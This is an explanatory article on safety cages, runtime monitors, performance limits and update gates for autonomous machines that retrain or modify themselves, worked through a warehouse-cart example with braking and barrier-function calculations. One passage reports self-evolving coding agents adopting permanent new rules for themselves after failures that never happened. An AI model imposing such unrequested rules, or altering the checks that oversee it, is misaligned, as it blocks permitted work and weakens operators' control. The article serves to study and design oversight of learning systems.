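# Safety cages and operator-set performance limits for autonomous systems that update themselves

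## What a safety cage is and what changes when the system updates itself

A safety cage is a simple mechanism, separate from an autonomous machine's main software, that checks what the machine is about to do and overrides any action that would break a fixed limit. Engineers fit safety cages to cars, aircraft and robots whose main controller is too complicated to verify, nowadays often because it was built with machine learning rather than hand-written rules. Operators can add a performance limit, which is a standard for the machine's measured results. If the results fall short, the machine must slow down, stop or go back to an earlier version of its software.

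Safety cages and operator-set performance limits are easiest to understand when the machine stays the same. But some machines keep learning after delivery or receive retrained software automatically, so a limit that engineers worked out and tested for one version has to hold for another.

### State, action, policy and update

A warehouse delivery cart, for example, carries goods from the shelves to the packing stations, shares the aisles with people and forklifts, and learns from experience how fast to drive and which aisles to take. The cart's *state* is its situation at a given moment, or as much of it as matters for the next decision, such as its position and speed, the weight of its load, and the distance to the nearest person. The cart has only its sensors' estimate of its state, which can be wrong. An *action* is something it can do next, such as braking a little or turning into an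 aisle. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in a given state. *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages* (Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah, 2021) defines it as a mapping from states to actions.

Reinforcement learning is one common way to obtain such a rule. The software tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time. If the cart slows at the blind corner by the loading dock, it does so because slowing there led to more reward in training, not because someone wrote that instruction.

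An *update* changes the policy, or something the policy depends on. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that improve after deployment, describes two loops. In the fast loop, which takes milliseconds to seconds, the policy π stays fixed and the robot applies it to each observation x to choose an action a = π(x). In the slow loop, which takes hours to months, a learning procedure E uses the robot's experience e to change its whole configuration s into a new one, roughly s′ = E(s, e). The configuration includes the robot's policy, perception, memory, task planning and its model of its own body. So a cart whose distance sensor has recalibrated itself may brake in a different place even though its driving policy hasn't changed.

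The resulting change in behaviour is a policy shift. The cart may act differently in a familiar situation, or it may get into different situations. For example, a retrained cart might drive as fast as before but take the aisle behind the canteen more often. This second kind of shift is easy to overlook.

### What the cage does

The cage sits between the policy and the motors. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial for control engineers, describes it as a function that takes the current state and the policy's desired action and returns the action the machine will carry out. The cage must first keep the machine within its safety constraints and then, as far as those allow, stay close to the desired action. The desired and actual actions are usually identical. When the cage overrides the policy, that is called an intervention.

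Kuutti and colleagues describe a simple cage for a simulated car that has learned to follow another car on a highway. The cage computes time headway, which is the distance to the car in front divided by the following car's speed, and time-to-collision, which is the same distance divided by the difference between the two speeds. It uses each number to set a minimum amount of braking on a scale from 0 to 1. For headway, the minimum is 0 above 1.6 seconds, 1.0 minus half the headway between 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, 1.5 minus the headway between 1.0 and 0.5 seconds, and 1 (full braking) at 0.5 seconds or less. Time-to-collision has a similar scale that starts at 2.5 seconds. The car then brakes by the largest of the headway minimum, the time-to-collision minimum and the learned policy's output.

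Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 24 metres behind another car at the same speed. The gap isn't closing, so time-to-collision doesn't indicate any danger. But the headway is 1.2 seconds, so the cage requires 40 per cent of full braking. The designers used both measures because the car in front might brake at any moment. The calculation doesn't refer to the neural network or why it would keep its speed, and an engineer can check the whole rule on one sheet of paper.

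The main controller can also be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016, during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground-collision system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system did the same job as a cage around a learned policy.

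### Where the term came from, and its other names

In automotive software, the term "safety cage" goes back to *Safe automotive software* (Heckemann, Gesell and colleagues, 2011). Driver assistance systems had begun to influence a car's motion by themselves, and Heckemann and colleagues worried that certification under ISO 26262, a forthcoming safety standard for car electronics, could be "very complex or even impossible" for functions that relied on complex algorithms. They proposed an architecture with "adaptive software safety cages", which engineers could formally verify, meaning prove mathematically that the software meets its specification. Their concern was complex algorithms in general, and learned controllers later turned out to be an extreme case.

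*Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018), a review of how to verify machine learning in cars, describes a proposed cage that monitors sensor data and divides the car's operation into a valid area, which counts as safe, and an invalid area, which could lead to a hazard. When the main function is about to cross into the invalid area, the cage triggers a safe action such as an emergency stop or a reduced operating mode. ISO 26262 grades functions by how severe the possible harm is, how often the dangerous situation arises and how well a driver could control it. Higher grades require more rigorous development. The proposal was meant to let developers build the complicated main function under ordinary quality management and apply the more rigorous process to the small cage.

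Borg and colleagues also ran workshops with the Swedish car industry, where participants used "safety cage" in a slightly different sense. Their cage would monitor the inputs to a neural network. If a camera image looked unlike anything in the training data, the cage would hand over to conventional software with no machine learning in it. On the warehouse cart, this type of cage would react to an unfamiliar image, while Kuutti's would react if the cart approached a pallet too fast, even if the image was familiar. Readers who see the term in a specification should check which type the author means.

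The idea has many other names, partly because people in different fields kept reinventing it, as Hobbs and colleagues note. They call it *runtime assurance*, and the aliases they list include safety filtering, active collision avoidance and sandboxing. The usual term in reinforcement learning is *shield*. Borg and colleagues describe a *safety supervisor* by Adler and colleagues, and Kuutti and colleagues credit the Adler group with five "safety cages". *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (2023) uses the term *dependability cage*, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) uses *runtime safety envelopes*.

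The backup controllers these names describe differ in how long they keep control. Some only rescue the machine and return control as soon as they can. Others, which Hobbs and colleagues call reversionary controllers, take over for good and finish the job in a simpler way. A cart with the first kind could brake for a pedestrian and then go back to its learned policy, while a cart with the second could lose the use of that policy for the rest of the shift.

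### What a performance limit does

A performance limit applies to results. The cart's operator might count how often people have to step out of its way over a rolling week, and decide in advance that the cart returns to its previous policy if the count exceeds a threshold. In *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other machines with bodies, each monitored condition should specify, along with the threshold, the assumption at stake, the signal and how often it arrives, the required response and its deadline, and who has the authority to confirm or resolve the event. The deadline is needed because detecting a problem doesn't help once it is too late to intervene safely.

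Performance limits need not concern safety. Diemert and Weber (2022), in *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, imagine a parcel robot whose designers or operators want two deliveries per operating hour. In their example, this is a goal that the system adjusts itself to meet. It would become a performance limit if a shortfall triggered a prescribed response. They also point out that safety often conflicts with performance, since the safest parcel robot is one that never leaves the garage. If an operator sets only a delivery target, a learning system may learn to drive faster to meet it.

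A cage checks each action before the system takes it, within a fraction of a second and without needing any history. A performance limit applies to the results of many actions, so it can't prevent the first accident, and it needs enough events before the count means anything. But it can detect harm that no single action would reveal. For example, the cart might discover a short cut past the benches where packers kneel to sort returns. The cage doesn't intervene, because the cart keeps to a permitted speed and brakes in time for everyone. Over the week, though, the number of people scrambling out of its way goes up.

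The outputs also differ. *CUBICS* (2026), which covers estimating the performance of machine-learning components, says that runtime monitors typically report whether a constraint was violated without quantifying how likely failure is. An operator needs that probability to know whether the cart has become more dangerous since last month. The cage can still help, because the operator can count its interventions. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists frequent activation of the safety filter as one sign of a shrinking margin, even when no single event is a failure.

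The update is a third place to put a constraint, besides the action and the measured result. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) argues that asking whether a robot may carry out an action leaves out an earlier question: whether a new version of its software should come into use at all, under what conditions, and when the old version should be restored. The checks that answer this question form an update gate. Nguyen and colleagues express the same idea mathematically by requiring every proposed configuration to lie in an admissible region before the robot adopts it. They also penalize changing the robot faster than anyone can verify the changes. At the warehouse, a gate might keep a newly trained policy in simulation overnight before it controls the wheels.

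### Three ways a system can update itself

How well any of this works depends on how the changes arrive. The most familiar way is the **retrained release**, in which a training pipeline collects data from the carts, produces a new policy and sends it out. The policy then stays fixed until the next release. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, would call this passive learning if only outside data or an outside schedule triggered it. They reserve the term "strong self-evolution" for systems that show some initiative of their own. That distinction matters less to the people who have to keep the warehouse safe. If retraining runs automatically every night, the cart that starts work in the morning has a different policy from the one they watched yesterday. But a release at least gives them a fixed policy to test.

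With **continuous learning in operation**, there may be no such object. The cart adjusts its policy as it works, perhaps going a little faster each day through an aisle where nothing has gone wrong so far. Each step may be too small to look like a new version, but the steps can add up to a large change by the end of the month. Nguyen and colleagues report that most humanoid robots avoid this by freezing their policies at deployment. However, a frozen policy performs worse as floors and brakes wear and managers move the shelves, which is the main argument for letting a machine learn on the job.

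**Agents that rewrite their own memory, tools or code** are mostly built on language models and are most advanced in software development. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent that repairs a program from one that changes how it will approach the next repair. It ranks changes to the agent itself by depth, from assets such as memories and tools, to the architecture that organises the agent's work, to the model's parameters. Deeper changes can influence more decisions and are harder to trace or undo.

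Letting systems update themselves can improve their performance, which gives developers a reason to allow it. Live-SWE-agent, one agent in the survey, writes its own tools during a task, and its success rate on a standard set of real software faults rose from 70.6 to 75.4 per cent. Another, DGM, modifies its own source code, and its success rate on a subset of those faults rose from 20 to 50 per cent. But in an experiment described in the same survey, agents responded to failures that had never happened by adopting permanent new rules for themselves in 15 of 60 runs.

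A warehouse cart could become a self-updating system without anyone quite intending it. If its language-model planner keeps notes and records that a certain aisle is empty after lunch, the cart's routes change even though its parameters are the same and no one has issued a release. An engineer who compared only the policy files from before and after would find them identical.

Switching between ready-made settings is less of a problem. Diemert and Weber's parcel robot can choose among configurations for different pavements and weather. If engineers fixed all the configurations beforehand, they could test each one, and the robot would be adapting without updating itself in the sense that causes problems here.

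### What carries over to the next policy

Hobbs and colleagues write that a properly assured cage keeps the system safe whatever the main controller does (there is a proof, under stated conditions), and that engineers needn't repeat the cage's verification when that controller changes. This makes cages especially attractive for systems that update themselves. But they also say that the guarantee depends on a model of the machine, and becomes invalid when the real machine deviates significantly from that model. An update can cause such a deviation even if the cage stays the same. Suppose the engineers assumed dry concrete when they calculated braking distances, and the old policy never drove on the wet floor by the loading dock. Their assumption held because of where the old policy happened to drive, and an updated policy could drive onto the wet floor.

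Performance figures are even less independent, because they describe the policy that produced them. A month of good results came from last month's cart, and how much they tell us about the new one depends on how similar the two are, which nobody has measured yet. Certification has the same problem. Levy (2026), in *Rethinking Safety Certification for Autonomous Systems*, reports that researchers at the University of Texas are looking for an alternative to one-time approval because such approval goes out of date as systems learn. Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023) found in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* that most existing standards still assume a design that is complete before operation begins.

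Suppose the warehouse has thoroughly tested its cart, including the cage and performance limits, and the results are good. That night the cart retrains itself. What do the limits that held for the old policy still guarantee for the new one?

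## Deriving the cage's limits from the hazards

A limit can remain valid after an update only if its derivation doesn't depend on how the policy behaves. Engineers therefore assume that the policy might do anything the motors allow. They list the harms the machine could cause and look for a measurable quantity that gives warning of each one. Then they use physics to work out the last value at which the machine can still avoid the harm, set the limit short of that value to allow for delay and error, and specify the safe state the machine should fall back to.

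### From a list of harms to something measurable

Masson (2019), in *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems*, followed this procedure for a robot that checks the brightness of airport runway lights at night. The robot drives along the runway by itself while an operator, who can't see it, follows the mission on a tablet. Masson searched for hazards by applying standard guide words, such as "no" or "other than", to each step of the mission. For example, when "other than" is applied to the step "load the map", one deviation is that the operator might load the wrong map and send the robot into a forbidden area. The search produced 1,623 possible deviations, of which 97 could do some harm. Masson grouped these 97 into ten hazards.

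Only four of the ten hazards suited a monitor: the robot moving too fast, entering a forbidden zone, hitting an obstacle, and being impossible to clear off the runway in an emergency. Masson left five others to operating rules, such as having the control tower confirm that no plane will land, and one, debris falling from the robot, to its mechanical design.

The quantity to measure is obvious for speed but not for clearing the runway. The first idea was for the robot to drive itself away, but the engineers would then have had to vouch for its navigation, battery, sensors and motors. Masson's solution was to have a person fetch the robot, which works as long as the person knows where it is. The monitor therefore measures the time since the robot last had contact with the operator, and stops the robot if contact fails. This measurement is only indirectly related to the original hazard of a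 landing plane, but a simple device can check it.

A fault tree helps keep track of such chains. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) uses one for an automated parking system, with the hazard at the top and its causes below, joined by "and" or "or". If causes are joined by "or", any one of them is enough to produce the hazard, so each needs a limit or some other control. If they are joined by "and", the hazard needs all of them, so reliably preventing one is enough.

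The next step is to find where the cage must act. Masson sorts the machine's states into safe, warning and catastrophic, so that the machine can't get from safe to catastrophic without passing through a warning state. The cage intervenes as soon as the machine enters a warning state, because braking later may not stop it in time. The warning band has to be wide enough to cover the furthest the machine could move toward the catastrophic value while the monitor detects the problem and the brakes take effect.

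### The cart's stopping distance

Suppose the warehouse cart is travelling at 2 metres per second towards a person standing in the aisle. The engineers guarantee braking of at least 2 m/s². It takes 0.2 seconds from the moment the person comes within the limit until the brakes bite, and the distance sensor can be wrong by 0.1 metres. The cart then needs:

- 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 metres during the delay
- 2² ÷ (2 × 2) = 1.0 metre while braking
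- 0.1 metres for the sensor error

The limit is 1.5 metres. If the measured distance falls to that value, the cage must brake, whatever the policy proposes.

Each input must hold in the worst case. The braking figure, for example, must be correct for a fully loaded cart with worn brakes, or the limit fails. The delay includes the time between two sensor readings, the computation time, and the time the brakes take to respond.

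The calculation also assumes that the cart doesn't speed up during the delay. That is reasonable if 2 m/s is its top speed and a separate governor enforces it. Otherwise the cart might be accelerating at 1 m/s² when the person comes into range, and the limit would have to be 1.73 metres. Engineers should include the extra 23 centimetres even if the present policy never accelerates near people, because an updated policy might.

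The person could also be walking towards the cart. Masson's robot allows for pedestrians moving at 5 kilometres per hour. At that speed a person covers another 1.7 metres in the 1.2 seconds the cart takes to stop, so the limit rises to about 3.2 metres. Masson doesn't treat contact with a stationary robot as a collision, because an operator may well walk up to it and touch it.

The cart's fallback is to stand still with its brakes on. This is usually fine, but Masson cites research that found most accidents between people and robots involve crushing someone against an object. A robot that simply shuts down may keep the person pinned, so the cart might need to release its pressure or back away a little. Stopping can also strand the machine. When the monitor halts the runway robot beside a forbidden zone, the robot stays there until someone moves it.

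Some machines can't reach a safe state quickly. The University of York points out that a road vehicle may need only a few tens of seconds to slow down and pull over, while a ship may have to keep operating for several days to reach port. The equipment the ship uses to get there has to remain trustworthy throughout.

### Limits that vary with speed and surroundings

A fixed limit of 1.5 metres would be too restrictive at low speed. At 1 m/s the cart needs only 0.55 metres, and a 1.5-metre limit would prevent it from ever pulling up to a packing bench with someone at it. Since the cage has the cart's speed, it can recalculate the limit at every reading.

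Road traffic needs a fuller calculation because the obstacle is moving too. The best-known one is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye and described in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They developed it partly because proving a car's safety statistically takes too much driving, which is a particular problem for systems that update themselves. They calculate that a car would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show that it causes no more than one death in a billion hours. The test would have to start again after any change to the planning software, so a car that retrained every month would never finish it.

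Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes each RSS rule as a condition paired with a "proper response". The car can check the condition now, without predicting anything, and the response avoids a collision if the car begins it while the condition still holds. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, express a similar requirement for emergency braking as EB(S) ⊆ S, where S is the set of states known to be safe. Braking that starts from a state in S must leave the car in S.

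For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the car behind and ρ its response time, a is the most it can accelerate during that time, and b is the braking it is sure to achieve afterwards. The speed of the car in front is u, and B is the hardest it is assumed to brake. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts braking and the third its braking distance. The last term is the distance the front car travels before it stops.

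Hasuo quotes example values of 0.3 seconds for ρ and 2, 4 and 8 m/s² for a, b and B. With both cars at 20 m/s, the distance is 6.0 + 0.1 + 53.0 − 25.0 = 34.1 metres. The highway cage by Kuutti and colleagues starts to brake at a headway of 1.6 seconds, which is 32 metres at this speed, so the two nearly agree. They wouldn't agree at other speeds, because braking distance grows with the square of speed while a headway rule grows only in proportion to it. The familiar two-second rule has the same weakness:

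| Speed of both cars | Two-second rule | RSS with Hasuo's example values |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 20 m | 10.9 m |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 34.1 m |
| 30 m/s | 60 m | 69.9 m |

With these values, the two-second rule gives a following gap that is longer than necessary in town and too short on the motorway. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) makes this general criticism of fixed rules of thumb.

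The RSS proof restricts the rear car during its response time only by a maximum acceleration, so the distance is sufficient whether the policy is good, bad or newly retrained. But the proof no longer applies if the car in front brakes harder than B. Setting B higher would cover more cases, but at the extreme the rear car has to treat everything ahead as stationary, which at 20 m/s means keeping 59 metres away. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that no value of B is both perfectly safe and usable.

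Koopman and colleagues also found a gap in the formula. It compares only where the cars come to rest, so it can miss a collision along the way when the rear car has the better brakes. Suppose the brakes in Hasuo's example are swapped, so that the rear car can brake at 8 m/s² and the front car at only 4. At 20 m/s the formula gives a safe distance of zero, because the rear car stops well short of the front one. But the rear car is slower to react and closes in by nearly 0.7 metres before its better brakes take effect. They add a correction for such cases. A warehouse could have the same problem if it fitted new brakes to half its carts.

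Surroundings are harder to allow for than speed. A car going downhill has gravity working against its brakes, and a car in a tight bend needs some of its grip for turning. On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, a car going down a slope steeper than one in ten can't stop, so no following distance is long enough. But a limit based on ice would make the car useless on a dry road.

Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operating conditions into narrow regions, each with its own proven limit. The uncertainty then lies in whether the vehicle has identified the right region. The warehouse could set separate distance limits for the main hall, the ramp and the loading dock, and apply the longest whenever the cart can't determine which area it is in.

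Newer proposals let software choose the limit. *VLM-CASE* (2026) notes that no single set of parameters suits all conditions, and uses a vision-language model, a neural network that interprets images and text, to adapt a car's safety envelope to its surroundings. But this puts a learned component back into the cage. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote model safety arguments for a British defence laboratory, keep machine learning out of their monitors because it might make them unverifiable. One compromise is to let the learned component lengthen the distance but never shorten it. If it then overlooked a wet patch, the car would be no worse off than with the fixed limit.

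### Whether a cage is possible at all

Before anyone builds a monitor, Bloomfield and colleagues would ask whether there is a safe and useful region of operation that engineers can describe with more confidence than they have in the learned component. They would also ask whether the monitor can detect that the machine is leaving this region while there is still time to act. *Safety Trigger Conditions for Critical Autonomous Systems*, which applies its method to a robotic walking frame, also treats the existence of a safety margin as something to establish, and offers an alternative for cases where there is none.

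The University of York distinguishes between extrinsic controls, which work from outside the learned component, and intrinsic ones, which have to work within it. A winged drone stalls if it flies too slowly. An instrument can measure its margin above stalling speed whatever software is flying it, so an extrinsic control is possible. Software that recommends doses for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is much harder to control from outside. A cap on the dose would prevent an extreme overdose, but a dose within the normal range can still be wrong for a particular patient, and the mistake may not become apparent until the patient is harmed.

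The same warehouse can have both kinds of problem. An outside device can measure the cart's distance to a person. But if the cart's planner confuses two similar boxes and delivers the wrong medicine, the cart's speed, position and braking all look normal. A barcode check at the packing bench would let an outside device detect the error, and looking for such a check is usually more productive than trying to make the planner infallible.

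Safety engineers traditionally rank controls, and the ranking for a self-updating machine is roughly as follows. The best control removes the hazard, for example with a barrier between the carts and the walkway. An extrinsic control such as the cage comes second. An intrinsic control ranks lower because the next update may undo it, and a rule that people must remember to follow is the last resort. Masson's runway robot still needed five such rules, so the lower-ranked controls are still necessary in practice.

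Even a feasible cage can miss some failures. Bloomfield and colleagues note that the monitor may not react if a learned component's output jumps erratically but stays within the permitted region. They also warn against feeding the monitor and the learned component from the same data, because a single fault could then disable both.

### Limits that are incomplete or too strict

*On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur et al., 2022) describes a warehouse robot required never to hit a wall. A program that builds controllers automatically from requirements reported that no controller could meet this one, because nothing in it ruled out a wall moving and hitting the robot, and the program treated that as the worst case. The problem became solvable once the engineers added the assumption that walls don't move, which a human reader would have made without noticing.

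Every limit contains assumptions like this, which may be true in one building and false in the next. Some warehouses have shelving that slides on rails, so the "walls" do move. Writing the assumptions next to the limit gives the people on site a chance to spot the false ones, but it won't catch everything. Rueß and Burton argue that engineers can't specify the right behaviour for every condition in open surroundings, partly because some conditions are unknown beforehand and partly because the surroundings change over time. Simulation can find some of the omissions. The parking study uses simulated runs to look for cases where the system became unsafe while staying within its limits, and then learns tighter boundaries from them.

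Limits can also be so strict that the machine can't do its job. Abeywickrama and colleagues imagine an automated vehicle at a busy market square, where people wander across the road without regard for traffic. The safest choice is to wait until the way is clear, which may not happen until the market closes, whereas creeping forward would get the vehicle across. With a fixed limit of 3.2 metres, the warehouse cart would also get stuck in a crowded aisle. If the limit varies with speed, the cart can creep forward, because at 0.3 m/s it needs less than 0.7 metres, even with someone walking towards it. The calculation doesn't show whether nudging people aside in this way is acceptable.

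Masson's robot had a similar problem. To measure a runway light, it has to pass a sensor 15 to 20 centimetres above it. Its two original laser scanners couldn't tell a low lamp from a standing person, so the only safe rule was to keep away from both, which made measurement impossible. Relaxing the limit would have been cheaper but would have endangered people. The solution was to add a third scanner, mounted higher up, and a second kind of intervention that stops the robot from steering towards a lamp but lets it drive on.

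Designers can test whether a cage is too strict before building anything. *SMOF* (Machin, Guiochet and colleagues, 2018), the framework Masson extended, automatically generates safety rules from a hazard analysis. It searches for rules that make every catastrophic state unreachable and, by default, still let the machine get from any non-catastrophic state to any other. The second requirement rules out a cage that prevents catastrophes by keeping the brakes on permanently.

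### Who sets which limit

The manufacturer knows the brakes, the delays and the sensor errors, so it should set the outer limits. The operator knows the site, including where the floor gets wet and when school groups visit, so it should be able to tighten those limits by lowering the top speed, increasing the required distance or closing an aisle. It should never be able to loosen them beyond the manufacturer's values.

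This division is safe only if the manufacturer tells the operator which assumptions the outer limits depend on. For example, the runway robot's stopping distance allows for pedestrians but not vehicles, because an operating rule keeps vehicles off the runway while the robot is working. If the operator dropped that rule, the limit would no longer be valid, even if no settings had changed.

For road vehicles, regulators may set some of the values. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the RSS parameters, because choosing each one means deciding what drivers may expect of one another. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, supplies some numbers, but modellers who work from it don't all use the same ones. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) includes a model that brakes after 0.35 seconds, while *Learning Responsibility-Attributed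 Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses a different model with a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, a difference of 8 metres of travel at 20 m/s.

Under the "tighten only" rule, an operator may narrow what the policy is allowed to do, but mustn't take away anything the cage needs to bring the cart to safety. For example, an operator who wants to protect crates of glass might cap the cart's braking at 1 m/s², but the manufacturer's 1.5 metres relied on braking twice as hard. Closing an aisle could cause a similar problem if the cart was supposed to retreat into it. Changes like these have to go back to the manufacturer for a new calculation.

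The learning system should not be able to change any of these values, because an update could then alter the cage itself. An updated policy may propose to drive faster or closer, and its results may even suggest that the limits are too cautious. An authorized person can then revise them, using the same calculation as before.

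## Building the cage: backup controllers, action filters and shields

Once engineers have worked out a limit such as the cart's 1.5 metres, they have to build a cage to enforce it. The cage can hand control to a simple backup controller, change the proposed action just enough to meet the limit, or look up the allowed actions in a table computed in advance. These designs differ in how smoothly they intervene and how much work they take to build, but the same short proof covers all of them and holds however often the policy changes.

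Backup controllers, action filters and shields all depend on a *safe set*, the states from which the machine can always avoid harm by taking permitted actions, under stated assumptions. This set is smaller than the set of states in which no harm has happened yet. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything, but it can no longer stop in time. The cage therefore has to keep the machine inside the safe set.

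### Switching to a backup controller

The *Simplex architecture* pairs a capable controller that engineers cannot fully verify with a simple one that they can. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purposes were to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while a system was running.

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares a system with a backup controller to a driving instructor's car, which has a second steering wheel and a second set of brakes. The student can drive badly as long as the instructor is still able to prevent an accident. The backup doesn't need the main controller's abilities. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a complex main controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The secondary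 controller keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier, simpler design.

At every step, the cage does the following:

1. It takes the action that the policy proposes.
2. It predicts the state the machine would be in one step later.
3. If the backup could still keep the machine safe from that state, the cage lets the action through.
4. If not, the cage hands control to the backup immediately, while a rescue is still possible.

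In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) call the states from which the backup can still take over safely the *recoverable region*. The region must contain no harmful state, and a machine under the backup's control must never leave it. They tested the idea on a simulated rover that has a top speed of 0.8 m/s and brakes at 1.6 m/s². The rover has to stop at least 0.2 metres from any obstacle, and it needs another 0.2 metres to brake from top speed. A further centimetre allows for anything that might stick out between two sensor beams, so at top speed the recoverable region ends 0.41 metres from the nearest obstacle. Ten times a second, the cage simulates one step with the proposed acceleration and checks whether the rover would still be in the region. The backup had to take over in 456 of 10,000 runs from random starting points.

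The warehouse cart can use the same rule, with full braking as its backup. When the cart is moving at 2 m/s, the cage does nothing until an obstacle is 1.5 metres away, then brakes the cart at 2 m/s².

For the cart, a formula describes the recoverable region. Many machines are too complicated for that, so their cages simulate the backup's manoeuvre while the machine is running and check that it ends somewhere safe. The F-16's ground-collision system, for example, projects its recovery manoeuvre and starts it when the projected path, plus a buffer, meets the terrain. Hobbs and colleagues point out that simulation copes better with changing surroundings, because engineers only have to update its parameters. However, errors in the model and the sensors matter more the further ahead the cage has to predict.

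With simulation, the backup also doesn't have to find a new safe path every time. If it fails, the machine can follow the last path that passed the check. Even a neural network can therefore generate the paths, since the machine relies only on those the cage has checked.

#### What makes a good backup

The cart can stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't, so its backup might fly in a circle known to be clear. Phan and colleagues also tested an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Its backup turns the pump off, which is the most drastic safety measure available but can't remove insulin the patient has already received. If a simulation shows that the patient's blood sugar would later fall too far even with the pump off, the cage therefore has to intervene while the blood sugar still looks normal.

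A backup also has to be available before anything goes wrong. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes a simulated quadrotor that always plans its landing together with a way to abort and fly into open space. The study compares this with a controller that looks for an escape only after a fault occurs, when there may not be one. The cart would make the equivalent mistake if it drove into a narrow aisle without checking that the aisle behind it would stay clear for it to back out.

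#### Handing control back

Phan and colleagues report that in the original Simplex designs, the main controller stayed off until a person turned it back on. The cage can instead return control as soon as the danger condition clears. But braking slows the cart and shortens its stopping distance, so the condition could clear almost at once. If the policy then accelerated again, the cart would move towards the obstacle in a series of jerks. Hobbs and colleagues call this *chatter* and warn that it can wear out actuators and disturb passengers.

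The usual remedy is to set a stricter condition for handing control back than for taking it. Phan's rover returns control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which is the 0.41 metres from before plus the distance the rover covers in five steps at top speed. The extra distance guarantees that the backup won't have to take over again for at least four steps. Another method is to simulate the learned policy for a while and return control only if the simulated run wouldn't trigger another takeover.

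That prediction could be wrong if the policy has been updated in the meantime. But the cage still checks every action after the handover, so the worst result is another takeover. A poor return condition can make the machine work less well, but the takeover condition still keeps it safe.

A strict return condition can reduce performance, though. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), which includes a trial on a real Clearpath Husky robot, one configuration had to stay in backup mode for 12.45 seconds before switching back. The architecture made it safe to use imperfect learned controllers, but it lowered their average speed.

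Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Case Study*, measured a similar drawback on a simulated Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot. They placed obstacles in its path that had not appeared in its neural network's training. Every 0.2 seconds, a verification program computed every position the robot might reach under the network's control within a fixed number of steps. If any of these overlapped an obstacle, a conventional avoidance controller took over. That controller drove the robot 27 per cent of the time when the program predicted 10 steps ahead, and 32 per cent at 30 steps. The longer predictions were more conservative, partly because their errors accumulated.

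This check predicts what one particular network will do, so if the system updates itself, the verification program needs a copy of the new network after every update. The basic Simplex rule needs only the proposed action and a model of the backup. Yang and colleagues assume that their avoidance controller is safe without proving it.

False alarms are also a problem, because people may respond by turning the cage off. To find out when an automatic recovery would annoy F-16 pilots, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. Hobbs and colleagues report that the designers concluded a recovery isn't a nuisance if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. One pilot thought that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off.

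### Adjusting the action with a barrier function

An *action filter* starts earlier than a switch and makes smaller corrections. It needs a number, h, that measures the machine's remaining margin. This number is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. For the cart approaching a stationary obstacle, engineers can use

h = d − 0.5 − v²/(2b)

where d is the distance to the obstacle, v is the cart's speed and b is its guaranteed braking of 2 m/s². The half metre covers the delay and the sensor error at top speed, and v²/(2b) is the braking distance. So h is the distance the cart would have left over after an emergency stop. At 2 m/s, it reaches zero at the familiar 1.5 metres.

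The filter lets this margin shrink, but only at a limited rate:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive constant, and 1 per second is a reasonable value for the cart. At that value, a cart with 2 metres to spare may use up its margin at no more than 2 metres per second. With half a metre to spare, the limit is half a metre per second, and with nothing to spare, the margin may not shrink at all. If the condition always holds, the margin after t seconds is at least its starting value times e^(−αt), so it never becomes negative. When the machine always has some action that satisfies the condition, h is called a *control barrier function*.

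To apply the condition, engineers have to express it as a limit on acceleration. The distance d shrinks at the rate v, and an acceleration a makes the braking distance grow at the rate va/b. Therefore dh/dt = −v − va/b, and for a moving cart the condition becomes

a ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

Full braking, a = −b, makes dh/dt zero, which satisfies the condition whenever h isn't negative. The filter therefore always has at least one acceptable action.

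The filter then chooses the acceptable action closest to the one the policy proposed. If p is the proposed action and u the actual one, it solves

minimise ‖u − p‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

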